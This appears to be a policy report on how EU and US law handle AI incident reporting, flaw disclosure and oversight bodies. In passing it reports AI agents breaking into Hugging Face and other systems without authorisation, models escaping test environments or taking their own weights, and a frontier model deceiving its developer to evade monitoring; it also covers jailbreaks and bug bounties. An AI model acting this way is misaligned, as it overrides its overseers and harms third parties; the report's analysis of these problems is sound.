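The American duty, which is not yet in force, would work in much the same way. Under CIRCIA, an organisation would have to report an incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it has occurred, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it. The government missed a May 2026 target for the final rule, which was still under White House review on 10 November. Poireault (2026) quotes an estimate from Frank Balonis, a security executive at Kiteworks, that about 316,000 organisations will have to comply. Large AI developers would probably be among them, because the 2024 draft covers all but small businesses in sixteen sectors, including information technology.

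CISA wants such reports so that it can warn others. Mascellino quotes Chris Butera, a senior official there, as saying that "one organization's detection is another's protection." CISA also wants better data so that it can link incidents that look unrelated, much as a product regulator collects reports of injuries from different hospitals. But security agencies can't wait for a pattern to emerge before they warn anyone.

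The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 also lets companies voluntarily share signs of an attack with each other, such as the address of a malicious server, and shields them from liability for doing so. The law expires on 11 December 2026 unless Congress extends it again. DiMolfetta's *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (2026) reports that banks, utilities and other industries want an extension to 2035. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) attributes the delay to Senator Rand Paul, who insists that a long-term renewal include a provision on speech.

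Even if Congress renews it, the 2015 law will be of limited use for AI failures that involve no attacker. Developers can safely share information about a hacking group, but the law's protection for "cyber threat indicators" probably doesn't cover information about defects, such as why their models give bad medical advice.

### Reports as a record of harm

The AI Act defines a "serious incident" by its result. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, quote the four harms on the list:

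- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

An incident is reportable only if the AI system directly or indirectly caused the harm, but nobody needs to have attacked the system, so a hiring system that unlawfully disadvantages women could be reportable. However, a cyberattack that shuts down a regional power grid for six hours might not qualify as infrastructure disruption, because the operator can reverse the shutdown.

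Under Article 73, the provider of a high-risk system has at most two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days to report a death and fifteen days to report the other harms. It must report sooner if it establishes that its system caused the harm, or that this is reasonably likely. A manufacturer under the CRA can report a break-in without knowing whether it has hurt anyone, whereas an AI provider has to connect a particular injury to a particular system. That can require medical records, logs and the cooperation of the hospital or employer that uses the system.

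The Digital Omnibus of July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties in one chapter of the Act, but Article 73 is in a different chapter, on monitoring after sale. Read literally, the article has applied since 2 August 2026. But it binds only providers of high-risk systems, and the main rules for those systems start in December 2027 at the earliest. Few providers are likely to report under it before then.

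Developers of the most capable general-purpose models already have to report serious incidents. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes Article 55, which requires them to report "without undue delay" but sets no number of days. The Code of Practice sets specific deadlines for companies that sign it. It keeps the deadlines of two, ten and fifteen days and adds one of five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes the theft of model weights by an outsider or by the model itself.

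Under the European Commission text, these deadlines start when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement. A company could postpone that moment by not looking, so signatories also promise to check police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. Their first report must describe the harm, the victims, the chain of events and the model's part in it. They then update the report at least every four weeks and send a final version, with a root cause analysis, within 60 days of resolving the incident.

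The Commission's draft incident form for high-risk systems still partly reflects physical goods. Sidhu and colleagues note that it requires a serial or batch number along with the software version. A batch number helps an inspector find faulty pumps in a warehouse, but it doesn't help with a chatbot that every customer reaches through the same servers. The software version might. The form for general-purpose models, as act legal points out, has no field to show whether a report is initial, intermediate or final.

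### California's four incidents

SB 53 sets out its own list of critical safety incidents, which New York has adopted for the RAISE Act:

- Someone accesses, changes or copies a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
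- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception that a test was designed to provoke does not count.

Deception is the only item on the list that developers must report even if it causes no harm. If thieves copy a model's weights and sell them abroad, the developer does not have to report the theft to California until somebody is injured. The Code of Practice requires the developer to report the same theft within five days.

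The injury requirement also weakens the 24-hour deadline, which applies when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Except in cases of deception, an event becomes a critical safety incident only after harm has occurred, so the urgent report will usually come after someone has been hurt, though it may still protect others. The report goes to an authority appropriate to the danger, such as the police, which need not be the Office of Emergency Services.

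California officials said that the break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, did not meet this definition's threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The article, published by Mission Local, adds that SB 53 did not cover later disclosures of unauthorised access by models from Anthropic and Meta either. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI, which had opposed the law, has since asked the state to strengthen it.

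A high threshold has the advantage of screening out minor reports, which could easily overwhelm a small office. The Office of Emergency Services must review every report that a frontier developer submits, according to the statute as reproduced by Counsel Stack. But if the threshold excludes a real intrusion into another company's systems, the state must rely on what developers choose to publish.

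### One break-in, hour by hour

Suppose a company with its European headquarters in Dublin sells an AI assistant as a phone app. The assistant runs on the company's own frontier model, and the company has signed the Code of Practice. Intruders use a stolen password to loosen the settings that control which questions the assistant refuses, and four days later a user gets hurt.

| Time | Event | Reporting deadlines |
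|---|---|---|
| Monday 09:00 (hour 0) | Intruders change the settings. | None starts, because the company does not know. |
| Tuesday 15:00 (hour 30) | An engineer discovers the break-in. The company blocks the stolen account but overlooks one changed setting. | The CRA's 24-hour and 72-hour periods start. The Code's five-day period probably starts too. |
| Wednesday 15:00 (hour 54) | The investigation continues. | CRA early warning due. |
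| Friday 09:00 (hour 96) | A user follows the assistant's instructions for mixing cleaning products and ends up in hospital with damaged lungs. | None starts, because the company has not heard about the injury. |
| Friday 15:00 (hour 102) | The company is still checking its settings. | CRA notification due. A CIRCIA report would also be due if that law's duties were in effect. |
| Sunday 15:00 (hour 150) | The company finds and corrects the last setting. | Code of Practice report on the breach due. |
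| Wednesday 11:00 (hour 218) | The user's sister sends the company screenshots of the conversation. | The Code's fifteen-day period for serious harm to health starts. |
| Thursday 11:00, two weeks later (hour 578) | The user is recovering at home. | Code of Practice report on the injury due. |

The CSIRT receives a warning about the intrusion almost two days before anyone is injured. The AI Office may not learn about the injury until more than three weeks after the intrusion. Neither deadline is unreasonable for its purpose, but the report to the AI Office may be the first official notice that the intrusion hurt someone.

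Several of the entries depend on how a lawyer reads the rules. The break-in probably counts as severe under the CRA, because the intruders damaged an important function of the product. The CRA also covers the company's servers, because the app cannot work without them. An assistant available only through a website might fall outside the CRA, though NIS2 could still apply. The Code's five-day deadline covers breaches that the model's involvement led to, but here the model was the target rather than the cause. A careful company would report anyway, because the Code treats theft of weights by outsiders as a serious breach even though the model is only the target in that case too.

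The company does not have to report the incident to California, even if the injured user lives in Los Angeles. The intruders changed the assistant's settings, not its weights, and SB 53's item on tampering covers only weights. If they had retrained the model to stop refusing, the same lung injury would have made the incident reportable, and the company would have had fifteen days from discovery to report it. Lawyers could argue that the altered assistant was a loss of control, but it's far from clear that the term includes control by an intruder.

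Now suppose the company itself loosened the settings in a faulty update. The CRA does not limit incidents to attacks, since its form has a field for whether the company suspects an attack. But a regulator might well decide that what an assistant says about cleaning products is not a security matter. Then only the Code's fifteen-day deadline for reporting the injury would remain, and the company would have no earlier duty to tell anyone that its assistant had started giving dangerous instructions.

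That gap matters more for AI than for most goods. A factory ships a few thousand faulty toasters a day, and they fail one at a time, whereas a faulty update to an AI assistant reaches millions of people within hours. Fifteen days is a sensible period for investigating whether a model caused an injury, but it is too long to wait before telling other developers or users that a dangerous fault is spreading. The CRA's three-stage reporting would suit such cases better, with a few facts on the first day, more detail by the third and the cause in the final report.

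### Confidentiality and blame

Companies have reasons not to report incidents, since a report may prompt an investigation and an injured customer's lawyer may seek a copy. Lawmakers respond partly with penalties. California's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53, including failure to report, according to McGuireWoods (2025). Lawmakers also offer protection to companies that report, and security law generally offers more protection than AI law.

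CIRCIA gives mandatory reports the strongest protection. Agencies may not use a report as evidence in an enforcement action, and the public cannot get it through a freedom-of-information request. The protection covers the report but not the events it describes. Poireault quotes Balonis's warning that the protection also excludes answers CISA obtains by subpoena, which gives companies a reason to report before the agency asks.

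The Code of Practice states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. The lawyers at act legal compare this to the EU's data protection rules, under which a company that reports a breach does not automatically face a sanction, but they doubt that the principle will hold in practice. Their doubt seems justified, because if a court orders the company to hand over a report that contains the chain of events and the harmful output, an injured person does not need an admission.

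Keeping incident reports secret also has drawbacks. The California Legislature exempted critical safety incident reports from the state's public records law, so other developers cannot read them and fix the same fault. The Attorney General and the Office of Emergency Services may pass reports on, but SB 53 does not oblige them to, whereas a CSIRT must forward a notification without delay. The Code's incident reporting commitments do not include warning users, which the CRA requires manufacturers to do.

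The federal government is considering something closer to the security approach. According to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), President Trump's AI task force met on 12 November to discuss how operators of critical infrastructure could disclose attacks without fear of legal consequences. Members also discussed national standards for how AI developers report safety incidents. The task force has not adopted either measure. If adopted, federal standards could replace some of the state paperwork, because SB 53 lets developers meet its incident-reporting duty by following equivalent rules that California has designated (Morrison Foerster, 2025).

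### What regulators are likely to miss

California's Office of Emergency Services is due to publish the state's first official figures in 2027, in what will be an annual anonymised summary. The figures may not reveal much, because so few companies build frontier models that even an anonymised summary could identify the one involved, and because the narrow definition may leave little to summarise. A count of zero could mean that nothing happened, that nothing met the definition or that somebody failed to report.

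*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which helped to shape SB 53, recommended incident reporting as a way to monitor harms after release and to find gaps in existing regulators' powers. A handful of extreme cases is not enough for either purpose. *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, argues that California still needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

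Companies also fail to notice some incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Those were failures in running services, where a monitor can at least measure errors and delays. Monitors are likely to be worse at catching a wrong medical answer, because it looks like any other successful reply. The developer may never hear about it unless the patient or a doctor complains. Article 73 does not help here, because a provider can report only the incidents it knows about.

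Public databases fill part of the gap, but they count different things. The AI Incident Database accepts alleged harms and "near harm" events. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, counts events that led to actual harm. The AIAAIC Repository includes events that could cause harm, but only if they have become public. Suppose an AI agent deletes a hospital's patient records and a technician restores them from a backup before anyone needs them. The AI Incident Database could list the event as a near harm, and the AIAAIC Repository could include it if a newspaper reported it. The event would probably not count under the AI Act, and the OECD would have to decide whether the brief loss of the records counted as harm.

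People who agree on what an incident is can still disagree on how many occurred. If a chatbot gives 40 patients the same wrong dose, a regulator could record one faulty model or 40 injuries. The Code of Practice allows a company to combine similar incidents in one report if they occur within the reporting period. This saves work, but it makes the number of reports a misleading way to compare companies unless the reports also give the number of victims.

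Sidhu and colleagues say that inconsistent definitions create friction because they determine who must report, but that multiple classification systems can be useful. The same database can serve a researcher who sorts incidents by cause and another who sorts them by type of injury, though neither can study an event that no company had to report.

### Near misses

The Code of Practice defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. A signatory does not have to report a near miss on its own, but its report on a serious incident must include any patterns of near misses that are reasonably connected to that incident. The regulator may therefore learn about near misses only after a serious incident has happened.

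Some researchers want mandatory reports to include near misses and minor incidents. Sidhu and colleagues describe the objection that this would burden companies and the authorities that read the reports. The objection is persuasive for chatbots, whose developers could classify thousands of bad answers a day as near misses. It is weaker for agents that escape a test environment or use a password they were not given, because developers should investigate every such incident anyway.

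Aviation has dealt with a similar problem for half a century. On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same terrain. United warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots did not receive the warning.

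Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports of aviation close calls from pilots, air traffic controllers and others. NASA does not license pilots and cannot punish them, and it removes names before it shares what it has learned. The Federal Aviation Administration can punish pilots, but it may not use the reports in enforcement unless they concern accidents or crimes. A pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a suspension. A report can serve as a quick warning to other crews and, together with thousands of others, as evidence that a runway approach is badly designed.

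AI regulators could copy the practice of having one body collect reports and another impose penalties. Anonymity would be harder to copy. Thousands of pilots fly the same aircraft, but only one company trains a given frontier model, so a useful description of a failure may identify the company. Reports from individual engineers would help only if the receiving body could also disguise their employer. Otherwise, it would have to promise that a developer's own account of a close call would not be used against the company, which neither SB 53 nor the Code of Practice does.

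## Who may search for flaws, and what happens to what they find?

Incident reports cover only the failures a company has noticed, and outsiders often notice a flaw first. Software companies have learned to work with these outsiders. For example, someone who finds a weakness in a web browser can usually report it, wait for the fix and then publish the details, and the maker sometimes pays them. Product regulators have no such arrangement, and AI companies have copied only parts of it.

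### From discovery to publication

In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the finder reports a flaw privately to the manufacturer and publishes it after a fix or an agreed delay. For example, a home security camera's app might show a stranger's living room to anyone who changes one digit in a web address. A researcher who discovers this writes to the manufacturer, which reproduces the problem, sends out an update and publishes a short description. The researcher then publishes a fuller account.

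Many such flaws also get a number in the CVE catalogue (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), a public list that the US government pays for. CVE-2021-44228, for example, is a flaw in a logging tool that thousands of companies had built into their software, often without knowing it. Organisations in different countries can use the number to tell that two differently worded warnings are about the same flaw.

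For decades all of this was custom. The European Union's CRA makes much of it compulsory for manufacturers of connected products from December 2027.

| Step | What the CRA requires | What remains custom |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | The manufacturer must test its product regularly. | Outsiders search if they choose to. |
| Private report | The manufacturer must provide a contact address and have a disclosure policy. | Researchers decide whether to report what they find. |
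| Confirmation | The manufacturer must have procedures for dealing with reports. | The manufacturer decides how soon to reply. |
| CVE number | Nothing | The manufacturer or another authorised body assigns a number. |
| Fix | The manufacturer must repair the flaw "without delay" and normally supply the update free of charge. | Researchers may set a deadline in days. |
| Publication | Once an update is available, the manufacturer must describe the flaw, its severity and the remedy. | The researcher and the manufacturer agree on when the researcher publishes. |

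A manufacturer must keep handling flaws in a product for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter. It may hold back the description of a repaired flaw until users have had a chance to install the update, but only if it can justify the delay. Its contact point for people who report flaws must offer something other than automated tools. Researchers who distrust the manufacturer can report through a CSIRT, anonymously if they wish. A flaw that a researcher finds in good faith doesn't start the 24-hour reporting period, because no attacker is using it.

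The CRA also requires a manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component to report it to whoever makes or maintains the component. If the manufacturer has developed a fix, it must share the code or documentation with them too. If a language model counts as a component of an app, the app's maker would have to report any vulnerability it finds in the model to the model's developer. This rule would not require it to tell the other companies whose apps use the same model.

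### How product regulators learn of flaws

A toaster manufacturer tests its own design before sale, and for most products the authorities accept the manufacturer's own assessment. The CRA also lets manufacturers of ordinary software carry out the conformity assessment themselves and declare "on its sole responsibility" that the product complies. After the sale, authorities learn of problems from customers' complaints, accident reports and inspectors who buy products in shops and test them. Authorities can also demand the manufacturer's documents. When a manufacturer recalls a product, it publishes a notice that tells buyers about the danger.

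Product law gives outside testers no formal role. A consumer magazine can crash-test child seats and publish the results, but the law treats it much like any other customer who complains. The magazine seldom needs more legal standing than that, because anyone can buy a child seat and crash it without the manufacturer's permission. A chatbot, however, runs on its developer's servers, so a tester needs an account, which the developer can close.

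Recall notices also follow a different timetable from security warnings. The manufacturer of a pram with a weak brake should warn parents at once, even before it has a repair, because no criminal is waiting to exploit the brake. If the camera manufacturer announced the flaw before it had an update, it would tell burglars how to look inside its customers' homes.

### What an outside tester risks

The researcher who changed a digit to see another customer's living room may have broken the CFAA, the American anti-hacking statute. *Department of Justice Announces New Policy for Charging Cases* describes a 2022 policy under which federal prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. Researchers qualify if they access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, take care to avoid harm, and use what they learn mainly to make that kind of device or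 service safer. Someone who demands money to keep a flaw secret does not qualify. Under the policy, breaking a website's terms of service is also not enough on its own for a criminal charge.

The policy binds federal prosecutors but not judges, state prosecutors or companies. *What Counts as “Good Faith Security Research?”* (Krebs On Security, 2022) reported legal experts' warnings that researchers cannot use the policy as a defence in court and that it does not protect them from civil suits. A company could therefore sue a researcher whom the government had decided not to prosecute.

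The policy's definition refers to security flaws, which creates a further problem for AI testers. A tester who shows that a chatbot suggests lower salaries to women has not found a way to break into a system. In January 2026, CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* quoted Ilona Cohen, chief legal officer of the bug bounty company HackerOne, as saying that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". HackerOne had asked the department for guidance on AI. Executive Order 14409 did not resolve this five months later, because its instruction to enforce the CFAA, as printed in the Federal Register, does not mention research. A researcher who uses an AI agent to probe someone else's server still has to rely on the 2022 policy.

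Copyright law adds another risk. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works, including software. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions on the advice of the Copyright Office. For the 2024 round, Jonathan Weiss petitioned for an exemption that would let researchers bypass access controls on generative AI to study bias and share their methods, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024). Supporters also wanted it to cover research on sexually explicit or copyright-infringing output. The NTIA, the government's telecommunications policy agency, backed AI trustworthiness research. Opponents said the petitioners had not shown the conduct would be lawful under copyright law.

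Shira Perlmutter, the head of the Copyright Office, recommended in its *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) that AI researchers be refused an exemption from section 1201, the DMCA's anti-hacking provision. The Librarian of Congress refused it. Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* quotes Perlmutter's reason, that the problems arose from "third-party control of online platforms" and not from section 1201. This is hard to dispute, since an exemption from copyright law would not reopen an account that a chatbot company had closed. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy calls the decision a partial win for testers because the Copyright Office also made clear that common AI research techniques do not by themselves violate section 1201. Perlmutter suggested that Congress or another agency might be better placed to help. The next round of exemptions is due in 2027.

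Companies' terms of use are therefore the bigger obstacle in practice. In July 2023 leading AI companies promised the White House that they would encourage outsiders to find and report problems. Almost a year later few had done so, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Stanford University's HAI institute found that some companies paid for reports of security flaws but prohibited outside safety research in their terms. A researcher who jailbroke ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini to assess a national security threat risked a ban or a lawsuit. In March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter calling for a safe harbour, meaning a promise not to punish testers who follow agreed rules.

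The EU leaves most of the legal protection of security researchers to its member states. The preamble to the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) encourages them to adopt guidelines against prosecuting security researchers and to exempt those researchers from civil liability, but does not require either. The same test could therefore lead to prosecution in one country but not in another.

### Proposals for AI flaws

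*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Shayne Longpre and co-authors, argues for applying the software industry's flaw-reporting practice to general-purpose AI. It calls for standard flaw reports, legal protection for testers, and a body that would pass each report to every affected developer. The Knight Institute at Columbia University notes that these recommendations build on its own long campaign to protect people who study social media platforms.

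AI needs a body to coordinate flaw reports more than cameras do. A jailbreak written for one chatbot often works on others, because developers train their models on similar text with similar methods. A researcher who finds one may have to report it to ten companies, each with its own form, and will probably miss the smaller firms that have built products on those companies' models.

Legal protection has advanced furthest, mostly through voluntary promises. HackerOne (2026) published a Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor in January. A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, take no legal action against it, grant limited exemptions from the company's terms and support researchers if a third party makes a claim. The promise covers only systems the company owns or controls, so a bank could not use it to authorise tests of a model it rents. HackerOne's announcement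 names no company that has adopted the framework.

Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice promise to give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to their most capable models. They also promise not to retaliate, in court or by technical means, against evaluators who test the models and publish what they find. Evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse customers' data or use their findings as a threat. The company can delay publication for up to 30 business days, or longer in exceptional cases, such as when publication would materially increase a systemic risk. But each company sets its own criteria for admitting evaluators, so a critic it rejects may not get this protection.

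CyberScoop reported that OpenAI and Anthropic have generally kept tight control of outside testing. OpenAI selects testers through an application process and decides what they work on, in some cases for only five to ten hours a year. Under its disclosure policy, Anthropic allows researchers to do only what is necessary to prove that a vulnerability exists, and asks them not to reveal it to anyone without notice from the company. It says it supports researchers' right to publish and wants only to coordinate the timing.

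Bug bounties, which pay people for reporting flaws, now cover some jailbreaks as well as conventional security flaws. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats a model's refusals across a set of questions, in these cases about biological weapons and similar dangers. The companies chose who could take part, and OpenAI required a non-disclosure agreement. A bounty on those terms can help one developer improve its safeguards, but other developers whose models may have the same weakness don't learn of it through the bounty.

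There has been less progress on standard reports. Jamison (2026), in *CISA, International Partners Issue Guidance on Vulnerability Disclosure Programs*, covered guidance that the agencies published in July. According to CPO Magazine, it recommends that organisations specify what a report must contain, how long researchers must keep a flaw secret and how they will receive credit. It also recommends a safe harbour from hacking laws. Organisations that follow the guidance will be easier to deal with, but each can still design its own form. The guidance is also about vulnerabilities, so the form may have no place for a tester's evidence of biased answers.

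### Flaws found by AI and flaws in AI

The US government has built something close to the coordinating body that Longpre and co-authors wanted, but for ordinary software. AI models now find vulnerabilities in code faster than many organisations can repair them. Executive Order 14409 directed the Treasury to form a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for such flaws, check them and help distribute repairs. The White House launched it as Gold Eagle on 14 July 2026. It is part of the Treasury and has support from the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and CISA, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*.

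People can report a flaw through VINCE, an online platform that Carnegie Mellon University operates with the government. According to the law firm Steptoe, they may stay anonymous or leave their contact details and join the discussion with the software's maker. Gold Eagle checks the reports, removes duplicates and ranks the flaws by urgency. Removing duplicates matters because several companies may use similar AI models to search the same open-source program and find the same flaw in the same week. Another law firm, Wiley Rein, stresses in *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) that Gold Eagle does not replace existing disclosure programmes or the channels for reporting an active attack.

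The clearinghouse coordinates repairs but does not require them, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). Hsiao reported in *White House bets on AI clearinghouse to close gap* (2026) that analysts doubted from the start whether it could get flaws fixed as well as found. A month later, experts interviewed for Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) called the government's promises overblown, though the programme could still help organisations decide what to repair first. That would help a hospital with three technicians and 400 new flaws, for example, choose which five to fix this week.

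Gold Eagle also depends on companies' willingness to share what they find. GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* says their trust is essential to its success. Some of that trust depends on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which Congress has yet to renew for the long term. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* advises companies unsure of the Act's protection to ask their lawyers about alternatives, such as contract terms.

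The order tasks the clearinghouse with handling software vulnerabilities and does not mention flaws in how AI models behave. Gold Eagle can help if an AI model finds a way into a hospital's booking system, but a nurse who finds that a chatbot recommends ten times the correct dose of a medicine has to take it up with the developer. Gold Eagle could also handle ordinary software flaws in AI products, such as a server error that shows one customer another's conversations. Lawyers can argue over whether jailbreaks count as software flaws.

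The government could extend Gold Eagle to cover reports about model behaviour, but its staff would find these harder to check than reports of software flaws. An engineer can usually confirm a software flaw by running the attack on the affected version. A chatbot might give a dangerous answer in 3 tries out of 100, then stop after an update that the developer made for another reason.

### Publishing a flaw that has no fix

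Publishing a flaw informs attackers as well as users. With ordinary software, most of that danger passes once users install the repair, which may change only a few lines of code. A jailbreak exploits patterns the model learned from an enormous amount of text, and engineers cannot trace it to a faulty line of code. The developer can often block the published wording within hours, but slightly different wording may still work. Retraining the model takes longer and can make it refuse harmless questions. If the developer has released the model's weights, it cannot repair the copies that other people are running.

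Software companies used to object to publication too. Some took many months to deal with reports or ignored them, and frustrated researchers published without waiting. Deadlines were a compromise both sides could accept. Since 2014, Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, has generally given makers 90 days to fix a flaw, then published it whether or not they had a fix. Makers have met the deadline in well over 90% of cases. Keeping the flaws secret would not have kept users safe, because attackers can find the same flaws on their own.

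That record is less reassuring about flaws that nobody can repair in 90 days. Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in processor design, are a closer comparison. Researchers told Intel and other manufacturers about them in mid-2017 and published about seven months later, in January 2018. Nobody could rebuild the processors already in people's computers, but the delay gave software companies time to write partial workarounds. AI researchers could accept a longer delay when a developer needs to retrain a model. They could also publish the kind of weakness they found and keep the exact wording that triggers it private.

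How long to delay disclosure depends on who could use the information. If a prompt reliably produces instructions for making a nerve agent, the developer has a good case for more time. If a chatbot recommends the wrong dose, an attacker gains little from knowing, while patients and doctors can guard against it immediately. Such a flaw calls for a quick public warning, as with the pram's brake, even if the developer has no fix yet.

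The CRA would not guarantee publication even if a jailbreak counts as a vulnerability, because its general duty to publish begins only when a security update is available. A developer that never manages to fix the jailbreak might never have to describe it publicly, though it would have to inform affected users if attackers were exploiting it. Under the Code of Practice, an outside evaluator can normally publish after 30 business days, with or without a fix.

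## What changes when security agencies oversee AI instead of product regulators?

A product regulator can order a company to fix or withdraw a product, but it has to give reasons, and the company can challenge the order in court. Security agencies know far more about attackers, but most have no legal power over AI developers and do much of their work in secret. The United States has relied mainly on the security approach in 2026. Officials have mostly influenced AI model releases by making requests, but once they used an export control order, which took two models offline worldwide.

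### Powers, expertise and openness

The EU AI Office supervises general-purpose models, while market surveillance authorities in each member state supervise most other AI systems. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, test models, require changes and seek fines. The national authorities have similar powers over high-risk systems, but most of the duties they will enforce start in December 2027 or later.

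EU product law also protects the companies. An authority must state the exact grounds for an order and explain how to challenge it. It must normally give the company at least ten working days to respond before the order takes effect. In an emergency the authority can act first, but it must hear the company as soon as possible afterwards. The AI Act extends these rights to developers of general-purpose models.

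Product regulators are weaker on expertise. An authority that has spent decades checking toys and lifts may have no staff who can test a language model. Many EU member states also missed the August 2025 deadline for naming their AI authorities. Product regulators also lack an intelligence service to tell them which foreign governments are trying to steal a model.

The US National Security Agency (NSA) is an intelligence service and cannot fine an AI developer or recall a model. Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* says the NSA has some of the government's deepest technical talent in cybersecurity. CISA, the civilian cyber defence agency, can give binding orders to other federal civilian agencies, but it mostly advises private companies. It has lost about a third of its staff, and in June it was on its third acting director in a row.

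The UK's AI Security Institute tests models with their developers' agreement and has no statutory powers. The government renamed it from the AI Safety Institute in February 2025 and said it would concentrate on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The change moved the institute towards the security agencies, but it still publishes much of its research and studies models that misbehave without an attacker. It recorded nineteen unsanctioned actions of this kind in tests this year.

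The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) falls between a security agency and a product regulator. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency, whose methods product regulators often use. But its evaluations concentrate on abilities that matter to national security, such as hacking and biology. Anthropic and OpenAI have given it early access to models since 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed testing agreements in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

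| Body | Type | Power over AI developers | Openness | What a company can do if it disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Part of the European Commission | Can demand documents and access, require changes and seek fines | Public rules; confidential company information | Respond before the decision, then go to the EU courts |
| EU market surveillance authorities | National product regulators | Can demand documents and order correction, withdrawal or recall | Public rules; written reasons for each order | Respond before the order, then go to a national court |
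| CAISI | Civilian measurement centre | None; tests by agreement | Publishes some evaluations | Stop taking part |
| UK AI Security Institute | Government research body | None; tests by agreement | Publishes much of its research | Stop taking part |
| CISA | Civilian cyber defence agency | Mostly advice | Publishes guidance and warnings | Ignore the advice |
| NSA | Intelligence agency | None directly; its director decides which models are "covered" | Classified benchmark | Decline to take part; no appeal in the order |

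### Executive Order 14409, step by step

President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026, two months after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking abilities. Mythos found more than 10,000 serious software vulnerabilities in its first month of testing, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*. A hospital can use such a model to find and repair weak points in its network, but a criminal can use it to break in through the same weak points.

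The first step is to develop a classified benchmark, a set of tasks that measures how well a model can carry out cyberattacks. The order gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to do this and to set a threshold. CAISI was already testing models by agreement, but no official had to make a formal decision based on those tests. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) calls the new process the administration's first direct engagement with evaluating frontier models before release, which slightly understates CAISI's earlier work.

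Under the order, the NSA director decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model", after consulting CISA and the White House's cyber and science advisers. NIST helps design the process, but the order doesn't require the director to consult it about a particular model.

A developer can then volunteer to give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". If the NSA gets access on 1 March, for example, banks and power companies might get the model on 31 March and ordinary customers some weeks later. The order doesn't limit the time between the release to partners and the release to the public. The government and the developer choose the trusted partners together, so officials can influence who gets a powerful model first.

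Finally, the relevant section of the order, as printed in the Federal Register, does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have created such a requirement, because the order does not rely on any statute that would allow it. The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government. This wording is standard, but it means that a developer who thinks the NSA has misjudged its model cannot use the order to appeal. On paper, the developer does not need to appeal, because it can refuse to take part.

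The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) points out that the order does not explain what happens if the government and the developer still disagree after 30 days. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, but Trump rejected it out of concern for innovation. The shorter period delays developers less but makes it more likely that time will run out before testing is finished. A developer could then legally release the model, knowing that officials might retaliate in other ways.

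### The order against Mythos and Fable

Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department gave a possible example of those other ways. It sent Anthropic a letter about Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the version of Mythos offered to the public. The letter required a licence before Anthropic gave access to any foreign national, "whether inside or outside the United States", as Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) quotes the company. The requirement even covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, Fortune (2026) reported.

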